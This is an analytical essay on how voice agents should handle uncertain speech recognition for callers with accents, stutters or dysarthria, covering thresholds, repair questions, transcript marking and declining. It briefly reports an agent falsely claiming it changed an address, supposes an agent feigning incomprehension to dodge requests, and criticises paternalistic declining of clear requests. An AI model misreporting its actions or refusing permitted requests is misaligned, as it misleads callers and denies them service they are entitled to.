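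The models made errors on at most 8.2% of the requests they did handle in any language. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the error rate among confident answers from OpenAI's model reached 29% in Urdu. When a model understands a language less well, it can therefore handle a smaller share of requests on an easy task and be wrong more often when confident on a hard one.

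Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for speech, which would measure error and coverage at a fixed threshold for people with different accents or speech disabilities. The nearest evidence is on speaker verification, in which a system checks whether a voice belongs to the person it is supposed to. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, cites work in which these systems could still tell speakers with under-represented accents apart about as well, but their scores became badly calibrated. A single threshold probably puts people with severe dysarthria most at risk, because commercial services get most of their words wrong. If the services also get most of the dates and names needed for a booking wrong, and the margins are roughly symmetric, a higher threshold would make the accepted calls less accurate.

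### Training for similar accuracy

Standard training minimises a model's average error, so a group that supplies a tenth of the recordings has about a tenth of the influence. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, instead minimises the average error of whichever group currently has the highest.

When Jones and colleagues retrained their models this way, accuracy before any abstention became much more similar across groups, and the distributions of their margins became more similar. Raising the threshold then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets at about the same rate as the random comparison, though small gaps remained for the birds and X-rays. The developer has to know each training example's group, but the finished model works without that information about its users. For speech, the developer would need recordings from people who have agreed to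 state their accent or disability. A surgery that buys its speech recognition from a supplier can't do this retraining itself.

Yao and colleagues give some indirect support for fixing the model before changing the threshold. They tested an older, smaller model that its developer had trained on examples in all 51 languages. On requests that it got right in both English and another language, it handled the English version only 1.8 points more often, compared with 8.6 to 11.7 points for the three commercial models. It also made more mistakes than they did, with errors on up to 13.9% of the requests it handled. The models differ in design as well as training, so the smaller gap may have other causes.

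Translating each request into English first reduced the commercial models' gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. This requires knowing the language of the request but nothing else about the person. A voice agent could benefit similarly from a recogniser adapted to the caller's speech, which would remove some of the difficulty before the threshold applies.

### A threshold for each group

A developer can also set a separate threshold for each group without changing the model. The developer collects recordings from each group, marks which ones the agent misheard, and chooses the lowest threshold that keeps errors below a limit such as 5%. During each call, the agent then needs information about which group the caller belongs to.

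A separate threshold for a group works only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within that group. In the speaker verification studies, a system could separate speakers well but gave wrong scores for some accents, and a separate threshold may fix that. For the callers the system heard badly in the surgery example, the threshold removed a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Lowering it would restore some of their coverage, but raising it might make their accuracy worse.

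Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, aiming for a 5% error rate. On new requests, the error rate averaged just over 5%, but the share of requests the models handled was still 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. Even with about 500 marked examples per language, the error rate in a given language exceeded 5% about half the time, because a threshold set to give exactly 5% can easily give more or less. A firmer guarantee needs a safety margin, which further reduces the share of requests handled.

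*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such a guarantee can reduce coverage. The researchers set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard science questions, with a limit of 10% errors. With one threshold for all questions, Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% of them and exceeded the limit in 11% of trials. With thresholds by difficulty, it never exceeded the limit in 500 trials but answered only 47.8%. About 11 of the 37 percentage points lost came from a statistical correction for checking several groups at once, and a less cautious correction might recover some of them. The researchers sorted the questions by the model's own confidence, so their groups were much easier to identify than groups of callers.

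Software can recognise written Swahili easily, but accents are much harder to identify. *The Voice Behind the Words* tested three speech models, and the best one identified a speaker's accent correctly 25% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing among the six accents. An agent that chose its threshold based on the accent it detected would usually choose the wrong one. Instead, callers could state their own group, or the surgery could sort callers by how often the agent had misheard them before.

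Callers within a broad group also differ. A threshold set for Scottish callers would suit most of them but might not suit a Scottish man who has had a stroke. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups, while abstaining based on confidence affects small groups unevenly. Narrower groups would describe callers better but leave fewer recordings for setting each threshold.

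### Setting coverage in advance

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, start from coverage. The operator decides what share of cases the system should handle in each group, and the method finds the most accurate rule that keeps to those shares. Among the cases it handles, the rule must also give every group the same share of favourable answers. If *g* is the system's output (1 for yes, 0 for no, *r* for abstaining), *y* the right answer, *s* the group and *α*ₛ the chosen coverage, the method minimises

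P(*g* ≠ *y* | *g* ≠ *r*)

while keeping P(*g* ≠ *r* | *s*) equal to *α*ₛ, and P(*g* = 1 | *s*, *g* ≠ *r*) the same for every group. The solution is a band of doubtful scores in which the system abstains, and both the centre and the width of the band depend on the group. The system therefore has to know each person's group when it decides. To set the bands, the developer needs examples sorted by group, but nobody has to mark the right answers, which makes this cheaper than choosing thresholds by error rate.

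Giving each group an equal share of favourable answers makes sense when an agent decides who gets a same-day appointment, but it doesn't ensure that the agent heard people correctly. An agent could offer these appointments to 30% of each group and still choose almost at random in the group whose symptoms it misheard. For Mrs Hague's date there is no favourable answer to share out, so only the control over coverage would be useful.

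Changing the confidence score can also even out coverage, without requiring any information about groups. Sahoo and colleagues replaced the usual score, the winning answer's lead over the runner-up, with the winning answer's raw score. With the species names, this cut the coverage gap (how far the least-covered group falls below the average) from 13–22 points to 4–6 points, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. With everyday objects, it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For CLIP on these objects, adding random numbers to the usual score did at least as well as the raw score on both coverage and error. Equal coverage therefore means little by itself, since accepting answers at random would also produce it.

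### Equal accuracy or equal coverage?

If an agent hears one group worse, it usually can't give that group both the same error rate and the same coverage as other groups. In the surgery example, if the agent had a better confidence score, the 20 highest-confidence calls among the 100 badly heard ones could contain one error, and the other 80 could contain 39.

| | Well-heard callers | Badly heard callers |
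|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | Handles all 900, 5% wrong | Handles 20 of 100, 5% wrong |
| Equal coverage | Handles all 900, 5% wrong | Handles all 100, 40% wrong |

The case for equal accuracy is that the caller bears the harm of a mistake and often can't detect it. A caller with a wrong booking may find out only when they arrive on the wrong day, whereas one waiting for a receptionist knows they are waiting. If equal coverage leaves 40% of a group with the wrong appointment, that group only appears to get the same service.

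The argument for equal coverage is that handing callers over can also harm them. The 80 callers sent to the queue may wait longer than everyone else, and if only the agent answers at night, they may have no service then. An agent can also have a low error rate while serving few people. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked language models to guess voters' race from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters, and 89.3% of those labels were right. A conventional program that labelled only the half it was most confident about was right 94.1% of the time. Haiku disproportionately answered "Unknown" for older Black voters. Partly as a result, its labels overstated the 4.3-year age gap between white and Black voters by six years. A surgery that studied only the calls its agent handled could get a similarly distorted picture of its patients.

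Researchers also disagree about whether lower coverage is a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues note that it can mean less automation and longer waits. Schreuder and Chzhen suggest that an operator might deliberately send more cases from disadvantaged groups to human experts, but warn that this assumes the experts will treat those cases accurately and fairly.

Which policy is better for the badly heard callers depends on the receptionist. In the earlier examples, a wrong booking has a penalty of 100, and a handover to a receptionist who makes no mistakes has a penalty of 20. Equal coverage then has a total penalty of 40 × 100 = 4,000. Equal error rates are clearly better, with a total of 1,700, made up of 100 for the one mistake and 80 × 20 = 1,600 for the handovers. But if more than about 29% of the people in the queue give up (assuming that going without an appointment is as bad as getting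 the wrong one), or the receptionist mishears that many of them, both options are bad and equal coverage is the better one.

The argument for keeping one threshold for everyone assumes that the agent's probabilities are accurate for each group, and that mistakes and handovers do the same harm to all callers. Under those conditions, Chow's rule gives the same threshold for everyone. Unequal coverage would then reflect only how well the agent heard people, and the remedy would be to improve its hearing. But evidence from languages and accents suggests that the probabilities are often not comparable between groups, and a long wait is worse for someone in pain.

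For bookings, prescriptions and other steps where a mistake can do serious harm, a surgery should therefore limit the error rate in each group first, and then provide enough receptionists to make up for the agent's lower coverage. It can check whether this works by counting the callers who get the right appointment, whoever books it. In the example with equal error rates, 99 of the 100 badly heard callers get the right appointment if everyone in the queue reaches a receptionist, compared with 60 when the agent handles every call. If half of the people in the queue hang up, the number falls from 99 to 59.

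## How should it ask again, and what should it tell the person?

If an agent asks Mrs Hague to repeat "fifteenth", it will probably hear "fifth" again. It would do better to ask a question she can answer in different words or without speaking. The wording matters too, because people whom machines mishear every day may take one more "Sorry?" as a comment on the way they talk.

### What each question demands

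A question is worth asking only if it removes enough errors, and that depends largely on its form.

| Form of repair | What the caller has to do | What the recogniser has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| "Please repeat that" | Say everything again | The words it has just misheard |
| Reading back the whole request | Listen, remember and spot the mistake | "Yes" or "no", then the correction |
| Asking about one doubtful word | Say one word or a short phrase | That word |
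| Offering choices | Pick one | An answer the agent has chosen in advance |
| Spelling | Say every letter | Every letter |
| Keypad, text message or screen | Press keys or type | Nothing |

"Please repeat that" works when a passing lorry has drowned out the speaker, but it is a poor choice for Mrs Hague because she has to say the whole sentence again. Asking only "Which date would you like?" spares her most of the sentence, but she still has to say "fifteenth", the word the agent had trouble hearing.

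When the agent offers choices, it can word them so that the answers are easy to tell apart. If it asks "Monday the fifth or Thursday the fifteenth?", Mrs Hague can say "Thursday", and the recogniser only has to distinguish that from "Monday". The agent must also accept "neither", because both dates may be wrong.

Spelling helps with a surname that is new to the recogniser, but the recogniser must get every letter right. If it gets each letter right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a ten-letter name right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The names of B, D, P and T differ by a single consonant, which slurred speech tends to blur. The alpha-bravo-charlie alphabet uses longer and more distinct words, but the caller has to know it. The agents in *τ-Voice* often failed at spelled names even with synthetic callers.

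Reading back the whole request can expose a mistake that the agent does not suspect, but Mrs Hague has to remember the sentence and notice the wrong date. Adding the weekday makes that easier. A long read-back would still be hard for someone with dementia.

Only the keypad, a text message or a screen avoids the recogniser entirely. These options need working hands, reasonable sight and, for a text message, a mobile phone and the ability to read, so they can't be the only alternative either. *Accessible voice UX*, a guide from the Australian accessibility consultancy CANAXESS, advises designers not to require more speech to fix a problem that speech recognition caused. It also says that people should be able to correct only the part that went wrong, and to switch to typing or touch without starting again. The guide offers no test results to support this advice.

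Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, asked 16 people what they wanted to hear when a voice assistant misunderstood them. Most of the participants spoke several languages or identified with more than one culture, and all had had bad experiences with assistants. They wanted short exchanges in which, for example, an assistant that missed the time of a lunch reminder would ask for the time and keep the rest. Several people suggested offering options, such as "10AM? or 10PM?", but "AM" and "PM" sound nearly the same, so "morning" and "evening" would be easier to tell apart. One man who mixes two languages wanted the assistant to offer to switch to his regional language, which might also have helped the Urdu speaker whom Emma answered only in English.

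Wenzel and Kaufman did not test their guidelines. Trials that directly compare these forms of repair among people whose speech is poorly recognised are hard to find. The ranking here is therefore based mostly on what each form requires the recogniser to do.

### Diagnosing the error before asking

A noisy line and an unfamiliar voice call for different questions, so an agent would do better if it could tell them apart. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, built a cascade that tries to do this. They left the recogniser, NVIDIA's Parakeet, as it was and trained four small networks on the numbers it computes internally:

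- One network looks for words that the recogniser got wrong because noise or a bad connection had distorted the sound.
- Another looks for errors in clean audio, where the word or the pronunciation is unlike the recogniser's training data. Accents belong here.
- A third looks for speech that the recogniser left out.
- The last classifies the distortion, for example as background noise, echo or a gap in the signal.

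A language model, GPT-5.2, receives the transcript with these labels and writes a question. If the sound was distorted, it asks the person to repeat the words or move somewhere quieter. If a word or pronunciation was unfamiliar, it asks what the person meant or how the word is spelled. The system treats a word with both labels as unfamiliar, because repetition would not help. The system can ask up to three times.

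On recordings of accented English, the networks caught 39% of the wrong words, while a conventional confidence measure caught 13%. Both wrongly flagged about one correct word in 90. The system still missed about six errors in ten, and it never asks about the errors it misses. In the test on Indian-accented English, 266 recordings with errors got no label and came out essentially unchanged.

Peng and colleagues also tried having GPT-5.2 correct the transcript without asking anyone, using the recogniser's alternative guesses.

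| Word error rate | Indian-accented English | Noisy financial calls |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 6.1% | 17.6% |
| Corrected without asking | 5.8% | 17.1% |
| After up to three questions | 4.7% | 12.1% |

Correcting errors without asking achieved little because the recogniser's guesses did not include the right words. But on clean recordings of people reading newspaper text, it worked about as well as asking. Asking therefore helped most with the callers and conditions that the recogniser handled worst.

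The researchers have not yet tested the system with real callers. GPT-5.2 played the user, and a speech synthesiser read its answers in one clear voice, even when the original speaker had an Indian accent. When the researchers cloned the original speakers' voices for the answers, the final error rate was 5.2%, and the improvement shrank by about a third. The clones had lost some of the accent, so real callers would probably benefit even less. In a separate run, the researchers passed the answers to the system as text. The questions then removed over 45% of the errors on the noisy calls, compared with about 30% when the answers were spoken. This is the best evidence here for letting people answer by keypad or text.

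In one published example of such questioning, the speaker said "We were dunzo", slang for being finished. The simulated user spelled the word out, D-U-N-Z-O, but the system still ended up with "Zoe". An engineer could prevent this by having an ordinary program join the letters, so that the language model cannot replace an unusual word with a familiar name.

The other example is a statement about bank loans, in which the recogniser had turned "our reserves" into "auto reserves" and "aggressive gradation" into "aggressive radiation". After three questions, the word error rate fell from 41.0% to 2.4%, but in answering them the simulated user repeated nearly the whole statement, and part of it twice, in a clear synthetic voice. The system had attributed the errors to noise and unfamiliar words, and nothing in the example suggests that an accent was involved. Mrs Hague would find that much repetition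 exhausting, and it would probably produce new errors.

### What people who stutter say

Voice agents often ask people who stutter to repeat themselves because the agent stopped listening too soon. Stuttering includes repeated sounds, stretched sounds and *blocks*, in which the person knows the word but cannot get it out. An agent that treats silence as the end of a turn will interrupt the caller during a block, receive half a sentence and ask the caller to start again.

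AImpower.org, a non-profit that works with people who stutter, has collected many such complaints. Its founder, Shaomei Wu, speaks partly from her own experience. In UC Santa Cruz's *Workshop aims to create speech AI for all* (2025), she attributes the trouble to companies training and tuning their systems on typical speech. But people who stutter strongly want to use these systems as effectively as fluent speakers do, according to the organisation's statement in the Speech Accessibility Project's *Project partnering with AImpower.org to recruit people who stutter* (2025).

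AImpower's researchers explain in *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) that speech systems fail people who stutter in different ways. Captions may include invented words when someone repeats sounds, while voice assistants may cut off people who block more often. Waiting longer before responding would help someone who blocks but would not prevent invented words. Either way, the speaker has the extra work of fixing the transcript.

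Other surveys found similar problems. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter. About 42% did not use voice-based AI at all, and a common complaint among the rest was that assistants stop listening during blocks, repetitions and long pauses. Apple surveyed 61 people who stutter and found that the main problem was being cut off or misunderstood. Both surveys were small and relied on people who chose to take part, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it happens.

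An agent can often avoid having to ask again by waiting longer for the person to finish speaking. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), which reports the survey of 61 people, also describes recordings of commands and dictation from 91 people who stutter. Technical changes to a consumer speech recogniser made it cut people off 79.1% less often and lowered its word error rate from 25.4% to 9.9%.

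The right length of pause varies, even for one person. Most of the people Toyin and colleagues surveyed rated their stutter as mild to moderate, but said it became much worse in formal or stressful situations and with certain people. Ringing a surgery for an urgent appointment could easily be stressful, and a second "Please repeat that" may add to the stress. But a very long pause wouldn't suit every caller. Wenzel and Kaufman cite research in which non-native speakers liked having more time before the system replied, while native speakers found it disruptive. An agent could let callers choose how long they take, for instance by saying "Take your time, and press the hash key when you've finished."

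### The effect of repeated errors

Asking again takes a person's time, and it can also upset someone who has heard the same question from machines for years. In *I don't think these devices are very culturally sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues found that speech recognition errors made the African American users they studied feel like outsiders and think about their race and where they came from.

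That study could not show whether the same errors would affect other people less. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Wenzel and colleagues that tested this. The 108 participants, some Black and some white, believed they were talking to a working voice assistant, but the researchers were choosing its replies. One version got 36% of the replies wrong and the other 7%, with the same errors for both groups. Black participants who used the version with more errors were more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem and were in a less positive mood than Black participants who used the other version. They also thought less of the assistant. For white participants, the error rate made little difference on most measures.

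Three of the five errors in the worse version were replies such as "I didn't understand what you said". The other two were wrong actions, such as playing Adele's "Hello" when the participant had asked for Lionel Richie's. The experiment did not separate the effects of the two kinds of error, but it suggests that a request to repeat can itself do harm, especially to people who connect it with a stereotype about how they speak. This is another reason to give questions a higher penalty for some callers. The experiment measured feelings straight after one session, so it does not show how long the effect lasts.

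### Can people help by describing their own speech?

Mrs Hague could tell the agent at the start of a call that she has had a stroke and that the ends of her words get lost. A human listener might use this to interpret what she says next. Current audio models mostly can't, judging by a test that used clinicians' descriptions of speakers.

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) used 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project for this test. The speakers had Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. Ten models transcribed each recording several times, first with no information about the speaker, then with the diagnosis, and then with increasingly detailed ratings of features such as imprecise consonants, slow speech and breathiness.

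The descriptions changed the word error rate by less than one percentage point for four of the models and raised it for five others. One of those five, a model that reasons in text before it answers, made errors on an extra 20% of words, partly because it wrote out its reasoning in place of the transcript. The tenth model's error rate fell from 49.5% to about 16%, but only because, without instructions, it had often described the recording instead of transcribing it.

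The researchers then gave two of the models the wrong speaker's description. It made no more difference than the correct description, and random text of the same length hurt performance almost as much. The extra text affected the models regardless of any information it contained about the speaker.

Training helped far more than speaker descriptions. After further training on the project's recordings, the model Voxtral-Small's error rate on new speakers fell from 13.9% to 6.7% with audio alone. A version also trained to use descriptions reached 6.6%, a difference that could be chance. It did equally well when given the wrong speaker's description. Descriptions did seem to help with the hardest recordings, and using them only there cut errors by about 10%. However, the researchers identified those recordings from the known errors, which a live agent would not have.

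Nobody in this test described their own speech, and none of the rated speakers had had a stroke. Mrs Hague's account of her speech might be more specific than a clinician's rating, but a model that ignores whose description it has been given probably won't use it much.

Examples of her speech would probably be more useful. Moure and colleagues cite a system based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that received a few recordings of the same speaker before transcribing a new one. It got about 5% of words wrong, but on different test recordings, so the figure isn't directly comparable with theirs. With her permission, a surgery could keep a few sentences that a receptionist had transcribed correctly. But Tang and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on personalisation makes disabled people do the work of fixing a system.

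People can also say how they want the conversation to go. An agent can follow requests such as "Please wait when I pause", "Ask me yes-or-no questions" and "Send me a text" without hearing any better. A surgery can store these requests for the next call without recording a diagnosis. This kind of self-description is worth testing separately, because it would change the agent's questions but not its transcription.

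### "I didn't catch that" or "your accent is unclear"?

An agent should not tell a caller that their accent is unclear. It usually doesn't know that the accent caused the error, and another recogniser might have understood the same words. The caller also can't do anything useful with the information. If they already suspect that the machine has trouble with people like them, the remark confirms it and puts the fault on them.

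An agent that says "I didn't catch that" takes the blame itself. Wenzel and Kaufman advise that any explanation should describe a failing of the assistant, never one of the user. They cite research in which people found assistants more likeable and more intelligent when the assistants took the blame and apologised sincerely. But Mrs Hague can't tell from "I didn't catch that" which part the agent missed, so she will probably repeat everything. The phrase may also be untrue, because the agent caught most of the sentence. If the agent says "I'm not sure whether you said the fifth or the fifteenth", it still takes responsibility, and she knows what to correct.

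If that fails too, the agent should say plainly that the system is having trouble understanding her and offer another way to continue. It doesn't need to guess why. A company that knows its agent more often mishears people with a certain accent can publish that fact, and the agent can tell every caller at the start how to reach a person.

Some of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants included compliments in the messages they wrote, but other participants disliked the idea. One said that overly personal praise from a machine would be "very agitating". Wenzel and Kaufman still recommend occasional affirmations, such as praise for someone's taste in music, and suggest that these work best when people don't notice them. A surgery should leave them out, because a patient in pain wants an appointment, and praise designed to work unnoticed is hard to reconcile with being open about the system's faults.

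An agent can also apologize too much. Wenzel and Kaufman cite an experiment by Cuadra and colleagues in which people thought better of an assistant when it noticed and repaired its own mistake, but could think worse of it when it tried to repair something that had gone right. An agent that expresses doubt about everything it hears would annoy the callers it understands, and the callers it misunderstands would take its warnings less seriously.

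Expressing doubt also changes how much people rely on an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When an answer began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. They still followed some of its wrong answers, but fewer. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

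Kim and colleagues' participants had to decide whether to trust an answer they could not easily check, and the people who read the transcript later are in much the same position. But Mrs Hague already knows which date she asked for, so the agent's doubt helps her only if it draws her attention to the date.

### Telling whoever reads the transcript

Suppose Mrs Hague also says "I can't take penicillin", and the recogniser writes "I can take penicillin". The sentence is grammatical and plausible, so a nurse who reads it the next day has no reason to ring her. Even if the agent told Mrs Hague that it was having trouble, the nurse wouldn't know unless the record showed it. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić observe that a faulty transcript records the technology's limits rather than what the speaker meant.

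The record should also show whether the person or the system is unsure. A nurse would respond differently to "Patient unsure about penicillin" than to "System unsure whether patient said *can* or *can't*". This matters especially for people who stutter, because listeners often misread pauses and repetitions as a lack of competence or reliability. If a transcript shows someone repeating the first sound of "no" several times, a reader could think they were hesitating about the answer.

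In the survey by Toyin and colleagues, people who stutter generally preferred transcripts of what they meant to say. The 30 speech therapists who answered a separate questionnaire preferred word-for-word transcripts, because they assess the stutter itself. Some people who stutter also want the option of word-for-word captions, which they think would help normalize stuttering. For a medical record, the intended words are the sensible default. The software should make any repetitions it removes recoverable, since people sometimes repeat a word on purpose.

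Having a person check the transcript will not always establish what the speaker said. Tang, Li and Wu (2026) report that even trained professionals find stuttered speech difficult to transcribe. When it matters what someone said, it is usually best to ask them.

The software should mark only the few details that could do harm if wrong, such as dates, medicines and the word "not". Marking every low-confidence word would not help the nurse much. When Kuhn and colleagues underlined such words, people corrected no more errors than before. Each mark can include what a receptionist would need at a handover, and show whether the caller confirmed the detail and how. Any program that summarises the call needs to keep these marks, or readers of the summary won't know which details are in doubt.

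### Mrs Hague's call

Suppose Mrs Hague phones her surgery and says, "Please move my blood test from Tuesday to the fifteenth." The recogniser writes "fifth" with high confidence. The surgery's software checks both dates, whatever the score, because people and machines confuse them.

"I'll keep your Tuesday appointment until we've settled the new one," the agent says. "I may have misheard the date. For Monday the fifth, press 1. For Thursday the fifteenth, press 2. To talk to someone, press 0." The caller presses 2. The agent reads back "Thursday the fifteenth, at ten past nine" and asks her to press 1 to book it. She presses 1, and the agent records the fifteenth, along with the fact that she chose it on the keypad and that the speech recogniser had heard "fifth".

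If she had pressed nothing, the agent would have said this instead of asking her to say the date again: "I'm sorry, this system is having trouble understanding you. I'm putting you through to reception. They can see that you want to move Tuesday's blood test, so you won't have to explain that again."

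## When may it decline, and what does it then owe the person?

An agent declines when it stops without doing what the person asked and no human takes over right away. This can be the right choice if a mistake would do much more harm than a delay and the person has another way to get what they need. That other way depends on the organisation running the agent, so the organisation largely decides whether declining is acceptable.

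### Wrong drugs and missing service

Suppose a man with asthma phones to order more prednisolone, a steroid, and the speech recogniser transcribes this as "propranolol", a heart drug that can bring on a dangerous asthma attack. If the agent orders nothing, he has to phone again tomorrow, but if it orders the propranolol, he could end up in hospital. A payment to the wrong account is similar, because the bank may never recover the money. Wrong orders and bookings may also go unnoticed for days.

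The argument against declining is that it lets a company report fewer mistakes without improving its speech recognition, and that it mostly burdens people who already get worse service.

Some of them are also the people who most need voice control. Cerebral palsy and ALS can affect the hands as well as speech, so a person who cannot reach a light switch may also be the one whose speech the recogniser transcribes least accurately. Telling that person to use the app instead does not help if they cannot operate a touchscreen.

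Chow's rule covers both arguments. If *H* is the harm of a wrong action and *D* the harm of declining, the agent should decline when its chance of having misheard is above *D*/*H*. The first argument concerns *H* and the second *D*. Companies are more likely to underestimate *D*, because they hear about wrong orders but seldom find out what happened to someone who gave up.

### A booking, a prescription and an emergency

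The numbers below are invented, on a scale where a wrong appointment does 100 units of harm. They apply when further questions have failed and no human is available.

| Call | Harm of a wrong action | Harm of no action today | Decline if the chance of mishearing is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a blood test | 100 | 100 | Never |
| Repeat prescription, two weeks of tablets left | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
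| Repeat prescription, last tablet taken | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Emergency call | 11,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

If Mrs Hague cannot come on Tuesday, she misses her blood test whether the agent books the wrong day or books nothing. Declining therefore doesn't help her, while a doubtful booking might be right. The agent should make the booking, keep the Tuesday slot until she confirms the change, and send her the new date in writing so she can correct it.

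The prescription is the best case for declining, but even there the decision depends on how many tablets the man has left, because suddenly stopping prednisolone after long use can itself be dangerous. The agent should ask how many days' supply he has, which he can answer on the keypad. It should also check his record. If he has never taken propranolol, a system that can only reorder his existing medicines will not send it, so the agent can rule out the most dangerous error without declining.

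Declining is almost never right on an emergency call. Sending an ambulance to the wrong address is slightly worse than sending none, because it keeps the ambulance from somebody else, but a caller who gets no help may die. If an agent answering the phone at a doctor's surgery thinks there is even a small chance that a caller said "chest pain", it should connect them to a person or the emergency services rather than handle the call itself. If a needless transfer does 20 units of harm and a missed emergency does 10,000, transferring is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 0.2%. A surgery would probably have to set the threshold higher, since too many false alarms would block the line for real emergencies.

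If a receptionist is free, handing over is nearly always better than declining. In the first prescription example, the man loses 50 units if he goes without and 20 if the agent hands him over to someone who hears him correctly. A surgery that lets its agent decline during opening hours is usually saving its staff time and leaving the patient worse off.

### Can the person accept the risk?

Suppose the agent tells Mrs Hague that it may have the wrong date, and she would rather take the chance than wait. People often take such risks, as when they send a letter by ordinary post although it might get lost, or ask a friend with bad handwriting to take a message. An agent that refuses to let her choose needs a reason.

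A person's agreement means little unless she knows what might go wrong and roughly how likely it is. The agent can usually tell her what might go wrong but not how likely it is, because its confidence scores may be badly wrong for people who speak as she does. Telling her "This system has misheard you twice today" would be more honest than giving a percentage. If she says "no" and the agent hears "yes", it will record consent she never gave, so she should be able to answer on a keypad or screen.

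But if she can press a key to accept the risk, she can usually press one to choose the date, which removes the risk. The question matters more when a person cannot check each action or wants to avoid checking. For example, a man with ALS who runs his home by voice may well prefer a system that gets one command in ten wrong to one that declines four in ten, because confirming every command tires him. For lights, music and television, he should be able to set the confidence threshold himself.

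The choice is less free when the alternatives are bad. If Mrs Hague accepts a 30% chance of the wrong date because the queue for reception is an hour long, the surgery has given her two poor options and should not take her agreement as evidence that the agent works well enough for her.

### The charge of ableist paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices, against their will, for their own good. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) uses the term *ableist paternalism* for kindly meant interference based on the mistaken belief that disabled people need help or supervision just because they are disabled. Examples include giving unwanted help, talking to adults as if they were children, and dismissing their decisions on the assumption that they don't know what they want.

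Their main example is María, who has had a stroke and lives alone. Her son, who lives several hours away, gives her a robot that monitors her health and sends him alerts. She doesn't want it. In their view, the robot acts paternalistically each time it alerts him without her consent, although robots lack a paternalistic person's intentions. They therefore call this *robot-mediated* paternalism and focus on the people who designed the robot and decided what it should do.

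Ghosh and colleagues wrote about assistive robots and did not discuss agents that mishear people, but their definition still covers some cases of declining. If the agent has heard Mrs Hague correctly, knows from her record that she has had a stroke, and declines to take her booking in case she is confused, it overrides her decision because of her disability. If it rang her daughter without asking Mrs Hague first, it would be doing to her what the robot does to María.

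The charge is weaker when the agent does not know what she said. It cannot override a choice it hasn't understood, and guessing would not respect her wishes any better, since a wrong guess would give her a date she did not choose. Once she has pressed a key for the fifteenth, the agent knows her choice. If it still declines because callers with slurred speech are "high risk", the charge applies in full.

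*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) argues that assistance is justified when it increases a person's ability to act, and becomes a problem when it replaces the person's judgement. In dementia care or rehabilitation, a robot may put the needs it has inferred above the preferences a person has stated. If this happens repeatedly over months, people can come to expect the robot to decide, and may lose confidence in their own abilities. The usual measures of success would not reveal these effects, because a robot that anticipates everything and leaves its user little to do will score well on efficiency.

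Much of this argument rests on workshops and earlier studies, so it establishes a risk but not how common the harm is. Andriella and colleagues distinguish changes the user makes, such as asking to go straight to a receptionist, from changes the system makes based on what it has inferred. They warn that if the system misreads someone early on, later evidence may not correct the mistake. As a precaution, an agent that adds a caller to a list of people whose requests it will decline should tell the caller, let them leave the list, and remove them automatically after a while.

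Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care can sometimes mean overriding a person's decision, for example when someone with dementia is about to do something unsafe, but they hold that care should always promote autonomy as far as possible.

### When somebody else would be harmed

A person can accept a risk for themselves but not for other people. If an agent misheard the dose of a child's medicine, the child would suffer. Someone who lives in a block of flats may accept that a voice system sometimes turns on the wrong light, but a system that sometimes turns on the cooker puts the neighbours at risk too. An agent that declines in these cases is protecting other people, so it isn't being paternalistic towards the person who asked.

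This reply is easy to apply too broadly, because almost every mistake affects someone else a little. A wrong booking at the surgery, for example, takes a slot from another patient. Receptionists make such mistakes too, and nobody proposes that they stop taking bookings. An organisation can test its reasons by asking whether the agent would also decline a request from a fluent speaker on a bad line who was just as likely to be misheard. If it would book for that caller, the risk to other people is not the real reason for declining Mrs Hague's request.

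The agent can also decline only the dangerous part. For the man with ALS, it can set a low confidence threshold for his lights and a high one for his cooker and front door. It can let him confirm cooker and door commands in a second way that he is able to use, such as pressing a switch or glancing at an eye-tracking screen.

### What the agent owes after declining

Suppose Mrs Hague rings at nine in the evening. Reception is closed, she cannot manage the keypad that day, and the agent can't tell whether she wants the fifth or the fifteenth. It could end the call like this: "I'm sorry, this system couldn't make out the date you want. I haven't changed anything, so your appointment on Tuesday still stands. I'm holding a place on the fifth and one on the fifteenth. Reception will contact you before ten tomorrow. Would you like them to ring or text?"

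An agent that declines has to make clear what has and has not happened. A caller who hears only "Sorry, I can't help with that" may not know whether her old appointment still exists. What the agent says also has to be true. In *τ-Voice*, an agent falsely reported that it had changed an address, which was worse than declining because the customer had no reason to try again. An agent might also falsely claim that it cannot understand a caller to avoid a difficult request, and outsiders need ways to detect that.

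The alternative must work for that person. A web form is no use to someone who cannot read it, and a second telephone line answered by the same software is not an alternative. Emma's reply to the Urdu speaker in Rotherham was accurate but offered no alternative. The surgery should test each alternative with people who would need it.

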